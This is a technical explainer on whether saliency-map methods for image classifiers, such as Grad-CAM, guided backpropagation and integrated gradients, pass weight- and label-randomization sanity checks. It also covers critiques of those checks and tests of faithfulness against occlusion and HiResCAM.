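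## Testing whether the maps depend on the learned weights

A bright spot at the center of every image did fairly well in the localization tests, so a map can find objects without reflecting anything a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more direct check, in which they replaced learned weights with random numbers and looked at whether the map changed. If the map for "tiger cat" looks the same with every weight randomized, it can't show what the network learned about tiger cats.

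### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

The first test randomizes the weights. Adebayo and colleagues used several methods to compute maps for Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. They then replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computed the maps again. Next they randomized the block of layers below it, and so on down to the first layer. This cascading randomization took 17 stages and left nothing that the network had learned. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see which layers each map depended on. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

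The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may be labeled 2. Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network until its predictions matched more than 95% of these shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Since both networks are trained, the comparison tests whether a map depends on the relation between images and labels. If the map for a CT scan stayed the same after a network had learned random diagnoses, it would not help explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

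### Measuring how much a map has changed

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the signed values and the other on absolute values, so strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps one small window at a time. The fourth is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each block of 16×16 pixels. Here "gradient" means a change in brightness across the picture, not the gradient of a class score.

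The result can depend on whether the maps are compared with their signs or by absolute value. For example, a method might multiply each pixel's brightness by its gradient. If four pixels have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and every gradient is either +1 or −1, the trained network might give the map (1, −2, 3, −4) and the randomized one (1, 2, −3, −4). The rank correlation between these maps is only 0.2 with signs but 1 with absolute values, because both maps then reproduce the brightness of the photograph.

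To interpret high similarity scores, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from three pixel-level methods with random noise. Averaged over 50 ImageNet images, all four similarity measures were within 0.005 of zero. This baseline suits noisy pixel-level maps, but they did not report one for smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's.

### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights and when they trained the network on shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches.

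Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight randomization test. Their maps showed no change in any of the networks, however many layers were random, and stayed almost the same when only one layer was random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation image was virtually indistinguishable before and after every weight was randomized. The label test was less clear. The guided backpropagation image of a digit changed, but it still assigned positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

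Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the input, as in the example above. The other, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. After several stages of randomization, the maps still showed the bird, and their similarity to the original maps was reflected in SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

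In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the similarity to the multiplication by the input. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without this last step. Without it, SSIM after randomization was roughly half as high, and the maps looked random from the third stage on. The signed rank correlation was close to zero either way. On a text classifier, where the input has no visible shapes to carry over, the results changed after randomization with or without the multiplication. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already pointed out that the method passes if the signs are kept, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*.

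The resolution of the maps therefore does not explain which methods passed. The plain gradient has a value for every pixel and passed, while guided backpropagation, which differs from it only in how it treats ReLUs, failed.

### Why Grad-CAM scored high on structural similarity

One of the paper's graphs complicates the verdict that Grad-CAM passed. When similarity is measured by SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's curve is at the top of the graph with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed, rather than with the plain gradient's. By this measure alone, the three methods would have to pass or fail together.

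The formula for SSIM suggests a reason. For a window in maps $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$ and covariance $v_{AB}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2 v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that depend on the range of possible values. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide. If a Grad-CAM map comes from Inception v3's final 8×8 grid, each cell covers about 37 pixels, so the enlarged map is almost flat within such a window.

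If neighboring cells differ by 0.2, the variance in the window is about 0.00006, far below the usual $c_2$ of 0.0036 for maps scaled from −1 to 1. The second factor is then about 0.94 even if one map slopes up where the other slopes down. For two unrelated noisy maps with a variance of 0.04, it would be 0.04. The first factor falls sharply where one map is bright and the other is zero. But it equals 1 wherever both are zero, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set large areas to zero. Two Grad-CAM maps can therefore have a high SSIM even if their bright regions lie in different places.

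This explanation is an inference from the formula, and the paper does not test it. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) provide some support in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, where they measured the SSIM between maps of different, randomly paired chest X-rays. Grad-CAM averaged 0.435 in one collection and 0.542 in another, compared with 0.239 and 0.200 for plain gradients. The high values for Grad-CAM may partly reflect real agreement, since lungs are in about the same place in every chest X-ray. Still, an SSIM of 0.4 or 0.5 can be ordinary for Grad-CAM and high for a plain gradient, so comparing methods on Adebayo and colleagues' graph requires a separate baseline for each.

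### Noise can pass the test

Binder and colleagues raised the opposite concern, that SSIM is too generous to noisy maps. In the second factor of the formula, the numerator is smallest at a covariance of zero, if one leaves out negative covariances. The factor is then

$$\frac{c_2}{c_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

which is close to zero when the maps vary strongly. Since the first factor can't exceed 1, the SSIM is close to zero too. Two maps of independent noise have zero covariance on average, so they get a nearly perfect score for having "changed". Binder and colleagues proved the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

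A program could ignore the photograph and use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator. Its maps would change completely with any change in the weights, so it would pass the test, but they would explain nothing. Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition for a useful map.

The objection applies most strongly to the plain gradient, because gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's good result. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so its result needs a different explanation.

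Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the effect of noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each photograph before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. Averaging made the two networks' gradient maps more similar, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but hardly changed the result for guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This kind of noise thus seems to explain a small part of the gap between methods, though averaging over 50 copies may not remove all the noise.

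Their other proposal does without similarity measures. It sorts the values of a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and compares the map $e$ of the trained network with the map $\hat e$ of a fully random one:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The score assumes that a random network's map is more disordered than a trained network's, so a faithful method should get a positive score. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients on this measure, which reverses Adebayo and colleagues' order. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a method that produces random maps.

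The entropy also has a weakness, because a histogram does not record where the values are. If the trained network gives a 2×2 map with a 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the random network gives one with the 1 at the bottom right, the histograms are identical and the score is zero, even though the bright spot has moved. This may be why Grad-CAM did badly, since a random network can also produce a smooth map with a few bright patches.

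Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the network is disturbed slightly and different results when the disturbance is severe. On VGG-16, for a group of methods including plain gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the original test scored 0.64 out of 1, the averaged version 0.69 and the entropy version 0.63. The averaged version is a modest improvement, but the rankings from all three are not very reliable.

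### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues' second objection concerns the order of randomization. Halfway through the cascade, the lower layers are still trained, so they produce the same activations for the same photograph. If these layers don't respond to some part of the image, such as the surface of a lake, neither a trained nor a random head can respond to it. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases, so the maps from the trained and partly randomized networks should stay partly similar.

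Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, and each strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. If the strong group adds a positive amount to the unit's input, the probability that the weak group adds at least as much is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

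This is 3.2% with groups of equal size and $K = 10$, and 9.3% with nine times as many weak activations as strong ones. A random head therefore tends to use mostly the same places that were active under the trained head. When the weights above the twelfth layer of VGG-16 were random, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked a face, a hat and the outline of a fish.

A ResNet's output changes even less at first, because the shortcuts carry activations around the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. If the output has barely changed, an unchanged map is not evidence against the mapping method.

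This objection weakens conclusions drawn from the early stages of the cascade and from the version that randomizes one layer at a time. It applies much less to the final stage, where no trained layer remains. The matching guided backpropagation images of the bone X-ray came from a trained network and a completely random one, so surviving trained activations can't explain the match.

Binder and colleagues accept randomization as a pass-or-fail test of whether a map responds to the weights, but they reject using it to rank the methods that pass. This leaves open how much a map must change to pass. Hedström and colleagues count any change as a pass, and by that rule every method they tested passed, including guided backpropagation.

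### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had determined the result. An MNIST image contains a single digit on a black background. A correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network's map may well mark it too, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps may therefore agree because of the image and not the method. ImageNet photographs, which typically show one centered object, could have the same effect.

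They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image more than a random network would. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and its images for a random network looked different from both.

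In another task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included the espresso, so the network had to learn to ignore the other picture. They continued training a ResNet-18 on such pairs until it reached 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients then marked only the espresso. For a random network, and for the ResNet-18 before this training, the two methods marked both pictures.

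Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on a few examples, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. The earlier failures still matter because users often want to explain ordinary photographs of a single object, and for those, a trained network and one with random weights can produce maps that look the same.

The choice of images alone also cannot explain why plain gradients passed on the same photographs. If a random network's map should mark the object too, the plain gradient map should have stayed similar when the weights were randomized. Noise could explain why it did not, so the two objections together make the plain gradient's success less impressive. Neither paper tested Grad-CAM.

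Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both of their methods meet it on suitable tasks. They suggested comparing methods on artificial tasks where the correct map is known.

### Chest X-rays

Two studies of chest X-rays tested Grad-CAM. The shorter one, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), used an Inception v3 network that detects pneumonia. Of the five methods tested, Grad-CAM was the most sensitive both to random weights and to training on randomly flipped labels. Plain gradient maps did not degrade significantly in either test, contrary to Adebayo and colleagues' result. The study measured sensitivity partly by how much the maps' overlap with radiologists' boxes fell, and on this measure a method that locates pneumonia poorly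 to begin with can show only a small drop. The study did not test guided backpropagation.

The larger study added guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and a second collection of X-rays showing pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). A method passed if the SSIM between its maps from the trained and the fully random network was lower than the average SSIM between its maps of different X-rays. Each method therefore had its own baseline, whether its maps were smooth or noisy.

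| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomization | Pneumothorax: pass mark | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomization | Pneumonia: pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |
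| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

Grad-CAM passed on both collections, but so did the two methods that had failed on ImageNet, and the plain gradient failed on one. On the pneumothorax images, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, while the plain gradient failed by 0.011. These results are close to ties, because the values varied by about 0.05 to 0.1 between images. Grad-CAM passed much more clearly on the pneumonia images, by 0.173.

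Arun and colleagues add that guided backpropagation stayed above its pass mark until they had randomized the last block. This fits its reputation for insensitivity better than the verdict alone does. They also compared how well the maps of trained and random networks located pneumonia. Training significantly improved the Grad-CAM maps but made no significant difference to the guided backpropagation maps. On the pneumothorax images, it improved both.

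XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image, located both conditions best but failed the randomization test on both collections. So its high localization score did not show that its maps depended on the weights.

### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to networks that draw boxes around objects in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They explained both the class and the box coordinates using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each, but not Grad-CAM. They randomized growing shares of the weights in three detectors and scored by eye how the maps for 15 photographs changed. They used six criteria, such as whether the random network's map resembled the output of an edge detector.

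The scores depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. They differed only on Faster R-CNN, where both versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. The EfficientDet-D0 result is weak evidence about guided backpropagation, because this detector has no ReLUs for the guided rule to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient.

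Tests on Faster R-CNN showed another weakness of SSIM. As the model's weights became random, the guided backpropagation maps turned into a checkerboard pattern. SSIM stayed fairly high even as the center of the grid moved across the image, because the pattern repeated.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris, using random labels and distorted boxes. The maps from all the methods changed, although for some objects only their intensity and texture differed. The amount of change varied between kinds of object, so the researchers recommend testing each class separately. Anyone who wants to rely on a map would have to repeat the check on their own network and images, since a method that passes on Inception v3 may not pass on another network.

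## Why Grad-CAM changes with the weights and guided backpropagation does not

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both send a signal backward from the class score through the head, so both calculations use the learned weights. But Grad-CAM adds up positive and negative contributions and removes negative totals only at the end, while guided backpropagation removes negative signals at every ReLU on the way to the pixels. This difference explains most of the contrast in the randomization tests.

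### Where the weights enter Grad-CAM

In Grad-CAM, the learned weights in the head set the sign and size of every channel weight, and those in the convolutional layers produce the feature maps. The backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing through the filters to the pixels, so the map cannot reproduce the edges in the photograph.

In the cat-and-dog example, channel 1 has an activation of 4 at the top left and channel 2 has an activation of 2 at the bottom right. The table shows how the cat map changes when random numbers replace the learned cat weights.

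| Cat weights | Top left | Bottom right | Map after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), learned | 8 | −2 | Top left only |
| (−1, 2), random | −4 | 4 | Bottom right only |
| (1, 1), random | 4 | 2 | Both, top left brightest |
| (−1, −1), random | −4 | −2 | Blank |

If we draw both weights from a normal distribution centered on zero, the top left is brightest in 43% of draws, the bottom right is brightest in 32%, and the map is blank in 25%. The other two corners stay dark in every draw because both feature maps are zero there. A random head can therefore move the bright region only to places where some channel is active.

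The map can vary even less if the channels are active in the same places. Suppose both feature maps had a 4 at the top left and a 2 at the bottom right. Any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would then give $(w_1 + w_2)$ times the same grid, which after scaling is either the same picture or a blank one. The matrix whose columns are these feature maps has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single column.

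Something similar happens in shallower layers. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) point out that Grad-CAM applies the same channel weights at every position, so it can't separate a cat from a dog if the feature maps respond to both. They used the pointing game to test Grad-CAM at different depths of a ResNet-50. At most layers it did worse than always pointing at the center of the image, which scored 69.6%. Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the head therefore depends on channels that respond to different things in different places, as those in the last convolutional layer do.

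### What the negative signals carry

In the example, the dog channel lowers the cat score and the cat channel lowers the dog score. These negative weights help distinguish the classes, and their effect continues further down the network, where one unit usually feeds several others.

Suppose two active units lie below the cat and dog channels. Unit $a$ feeds both channels with a weight of 1. Unit $b$ feeds the cat channel with a weight of 1 and the dog channel with a weight of 2. The signals that reach the channels are (2, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 3) for "dog".

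| Rule | Signal at $a$ and $b$ for "cat" | Signal at $a$ and $b$ for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (2, 5) | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (3, 6) | 0.95 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of signals differ only in scale. With plain gradients, unit $b$ gets a signal of zero for "cat" because its two contributions, 2 and −2, cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the −2, so $b$ looks as important as $a$. After one layer, the signals for the two classes are already much more alike.

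Sixt and colleagues proved what happens over many layers for a related group of methods. These include versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that count only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. The product of an endless sequence of such matrices approaches rank one:

$$A_1 A_2 \cdots A_n \to c\,\gamma^T.$$

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The resulting picture is $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, where $v$ is the signal that starts at the class score, $c$ is a fixed pattern, and $\gamma^T v$ is a single number. Changing the class or randomizing the head changes only that number, which scaling for display removes.

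Multiplying repeatedly by the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

shows the effect. If "cat" starts as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), they become (2, 1) and (1, 2) after one step, (5, 4) and (4, 5) after two, and (41, 40) and (40, 41) after four. Each step mixes the two entries without subtracting anything, so the difference between the classes shrinks relative to what they share. A real network has a limited number of layers, but the convergence is fast. Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, and after seven multiplications the columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

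The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals but keeps the negative weights inside each layer, and whose backward pass is not linear. If the cat and dog channels each led back to separate pixels, guided backpropagation would still mark different places for the two classes. The evidence that it converges comes from measurements. For each of 200 images, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at the final layer with five random signals, sent them backward through the network and compared their directions in pairs. For almost every method that modifies the backward pass, including guided backpropagation, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99.

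The main exception was DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is strong evidence that the interaction preserves information about the class.

### Why the picture looks like the photograph

Convergence explains why the picture barely depends on the class, but not why it resembles the photograph. Nie and colleagues answered this for a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a linear layer. Let $y$ be one patch of the image, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $V_i$ the weight that links that filter's output at this patch to the class score. All weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. With many filters, the average signal that guided backpropagation returns to the patch is approximately

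$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^T y > 0]\,w_i \;\approx\; \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The result is a scaled copy of the patch. A filter is active only if it resembles the patch to some degree, and guided backpropagation sums the active filters with weights that are never negative. The resemblance accumulates in the sum, while the random differences between filters average out. Apart from its scale, the result does not depend on the class.

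For the plain gradient, $V_i$ replaces $\max(V_i, 0)$. About half the active filters then count negatively, the resemblance cancels on average, and what remains is close to random noise. Randomizing the weights thus turns the plain gradient into noise but turns guided backpropagation into a copy of the image. (The copy is approximate even in theory, because the formula keeps each patch's pattern but not its strength. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches are equally strong.)

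Convolution matters because its filters are small. A 3×3 filter on a color image has only 27 weights, so averaging over a moderate number of filters is enough. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels produced a recognizable cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise, and even 70,000 units on a smaller version of the image did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

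Adebayo and colleagues analyze a simpler network in which plain gradients also draw edges. It has a single 3×3 filter followed by a ReLU, and its output is the sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In an evenly colored area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, and a line appears. The edges don't cancel because every output weight is +1, rather than a mix of positive and negative values.

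### Trained networks

The formula for random weights does not apply directly to a trained network, where guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues claim that this part is the same for every class. They base this on two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, whose weights had nearly identical histograms. This is weak support, since two units can have the same histogram with their large weights in different positions.

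Their experiments with partly trained networks are more convincing. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation image. Once all the convolutional layers had their trained weights, loading the fully connected layers too made almost no difference. They also randomized single layers of the fully trained network. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the image, randomizing a layer in the third block brought back much of the background, and randomizing a layer in the fifth block left the image clean.

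Guided backpropagation therefore depends on learned weights, mostly those in the early convolutional layers. Adebayo and colleagues reported that its images never changed, however many layers they randomized, but Sixt and colleagues obtained different images and confirmed a bug in the earlier code, which had kept the images from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. The main result still holds, because the guided backpropagation image stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's last layer. The image therefore can't explain why the network scored "tiger cat" above "boxer".

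### Why multiplying by Grad-CAM does not help

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture by a Grad-CAM map, which does respond to the head. In the earlier example, the products were 0.72 for the edge of a stripe and 0.09 for the plain fur beside it. If a random head lowers the Grad-CAM value of both pixels from 0.9 to 0.3, the products become 0.24 and 0.03. The stripe is darker but still eight times as bright as the fur. If the Grad-CAM value is zero, both disappear. No choice of channel weights can make the fur brighter than the stripe.

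Guided Grad-CAM should still change wherever the Grad-CAM map changes, yet Adebayo and colleagues surprisingly saw no change in it. The bug may be part of the reason, and another experiment in the same paper suggests a second reason. They multiplied a fixed image by two unrelated random patterns, and the structure of the image dominated both products, especially when most of the image was zero. Guided backpropagation images are also close to zero away from the outlines, so two Guided Grad-CAM images can look alike even if their Grad-CAM maps differ. In the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, Guided Grad-CAM changed enough to pass on both collections, which is more consistent with the formula than no change would be.

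### Coarse grids or signed weights

Grad-CAM's coarse grid is unlikely to explain why its maps changed, since the detailed maps from plain gradients changed too. But noise may have helped plain gradients pass the test, so this comparison is not conclusive.

A better test is to change the treatment of signs without changing the resolution. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) did this in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. For images from Pascal VOC 2007, they used VGG-16 to compute one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class, then measured the correlation between the two. A class-discriminative method should produce maps with a low correlation.

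| Method | Negative values dropped or made positive | Signs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, compared with plain gradients | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad, a stricter variant of guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The only change to Grad-CAM was to take absolute values before adding up the channels. The grid stayed the same, but the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69, and the maps stopped changing when Khakzar and colleagues randomized the network's weights. They also checked the map for the top class against objects of every class in the photograph. The share of hits fell from 74.1% to 48.9% for ordinary Grad-CAM, as expected if each class needs its own map. With absolute values it fell only from 60.4% to 58.1%, so the maps for different classes mostly pointed to the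 same object.

Taking absolute values has a large effect because it prevents channels from canceling each other. Suppose $K$ channels are equally active at some position and their weights are drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. If we keep the signs, the sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so the position can be bright with one set of weights and dark with another. With absolute values, every channel adds something, and the standard deviation of the sum is about $0.76/\sqrt{K}$ of its average, or 3% for 512 channels. The map is therefore almost the same for every random head and shows where the network is active, whatever the cause. Guided backpropagation similarly recovers the image in a random network because it adds many contributions without letting them cancel.

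Keeping the signs does not guarantee a useful map, though. Khakzar and colleagues note that plain gradients still looked much the same for different classes on many images, despite the lower correlation.

Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for different classes even at coarse layers. Rebuffi and colleagues applied it at several depths of VGG-16, including the coarse layers near the head, and compared the maps for the most and least likely classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation was close to 1 at every depth. For Grad-CAM and two other methods that add up signed values, it was negative. They attribute the negative correlation to the network having learned that evidence for one of these classes counts against the other.

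More recently, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared several coarse maps computed from the same 8×8 layer of a brain-scan classifier. They randomized the head, then progressively more of the layers below it. The table gives the absolute rank correlation between the new and original maps, averaged over 60 scans and five sets of random weights. Because the values are absolute, even unrelated maps score somewhat above zero.

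| Method | Only the head random | Random down to a middle block | Random down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM uses only activations and shows the pattern that accounts for most of their variation, so its map can't change when only the head is random. LayerCAM uses gradients of the class score, but it sets the negative ones to zero before multiplying them by the activations, and its map barely changes. Grad-CAM++ also removes negative gradients but averages the rest into one weight per channel, and its map changes more. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM keep the signs until they have added up the channels, and their maps change the most of the six methods.

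XGrad-CAM fits this order less well, since it keeps the signs but changes less than Grad-CAM does. It rescales its weights in a way that assumes activations are never negative, but some activations in this network are negative, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of signs.

Once the randomization reaches the convolutional layers, the feature maps change and Eigen-CAM's correlation drops to about 0.5 and then 0.4. Its map depends on what the network learned only through the weights that produce the feature maps, and those weights are the same for every class.

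## Checking whether the highlighted places are the ones the network used

The randomization tests show that Grad-CAM responds to what a network has learned, and the localization benchmarks show that its maps often cover the object. Neither checks whether a map marks the regions the network used to compute a particular score, so a map that changes with the learned weights can still point to the wrong places. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks what the network used for its output, and measuring it requires an independent way to find out what the network used.

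### Comparing the maps with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method as their reference. They covered part of each image with a sliding square and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. They tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp and smooth results. They then computed the rank correlation between these occlusion maps and the maps from each of five methods, averaged over 2,510 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007.

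| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. The order in the table supports this for the methods they tested, but every correlation is weak. If the values in both maps followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.254 would mean that two randomly chosen positions have the same order in both maps about 59% of the time. The figure would be 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for unrelated maps.

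Occlusion also makes errors, so not all of the disagreement counts against Grad-CAM. If the network can recognize a cat from either ear alone, covering one ear barely lowers the score, and the occlusion map marks neither. The square can also introduce false evidence. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that black squares add sharp edges, which may resemble features of some class. CAM's lower figure may also be partly due to its rebuilt network. The comparison therefore gives a rough ranking of the methods but doesn't show how faithful the best of them is. For some networks, the formulas give a more definite answer.

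### What averaging the gradients can hide

Grad-CAM's single weight per channel can mislead when the head treats positions differently. The simplest such head is one fully connected layer directly after the last feature maps, with a separate weight for every position in every channel. Two small examples with one feature map show the possible errors.

In the first, the activations and their weights are

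$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight. This gives 8, all of it from the top left. The gradient at each position equals the weight there, so Grad-CAM's channel weight is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1, and its map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

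The two top cells are equally bright, although the head's score does not depend on the activation of the one on the right.

In the second example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is 6, again all from the top left. But the weights average zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

Draelos and Carin point out that each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map has the same pattern as its feature map, or that pattern with every sign reversed. If the head uses a cat detector's response on the left of the image and ignores it on the right, the map can't show the difference, because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions.

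### Keeping a separate weight at each position

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

In the two examples, this gives 8 and 6 at the top left and zero everywhere else. When the head is a single fully connected layer, the gradients are its weights, and the map before any ReLU adds up to the class score minus the bias. Each cell is exactly what that position contributes to the score. With average pooling, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, up to a constant factor. Zhang and Günther found that the results for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on ImageNet differed only in the last decimal place.

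The guarantee does not hold when the head has hidden layers. In the earlier example with two hidden units, HiResCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM, and the map's values before the ReLU add up to 6, although the score is 3. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so neither method has a guarantee for it. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that is guaranteed to mark only the places used by an arbitrary convolutional network. For sensitive applications, they recommended a network whose head allows an exact map.

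To compare HiResCAM and Grad-CAM in practice, they trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling on Pascal VOC 2012. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used was zero for every class, which is guaranteed because the same formula defines both the map and the reference. Grad-CAM's distances are more informative. On ResNet-34 they ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, so Grad-CAM's gradient averaging also alters maps in trained networks.

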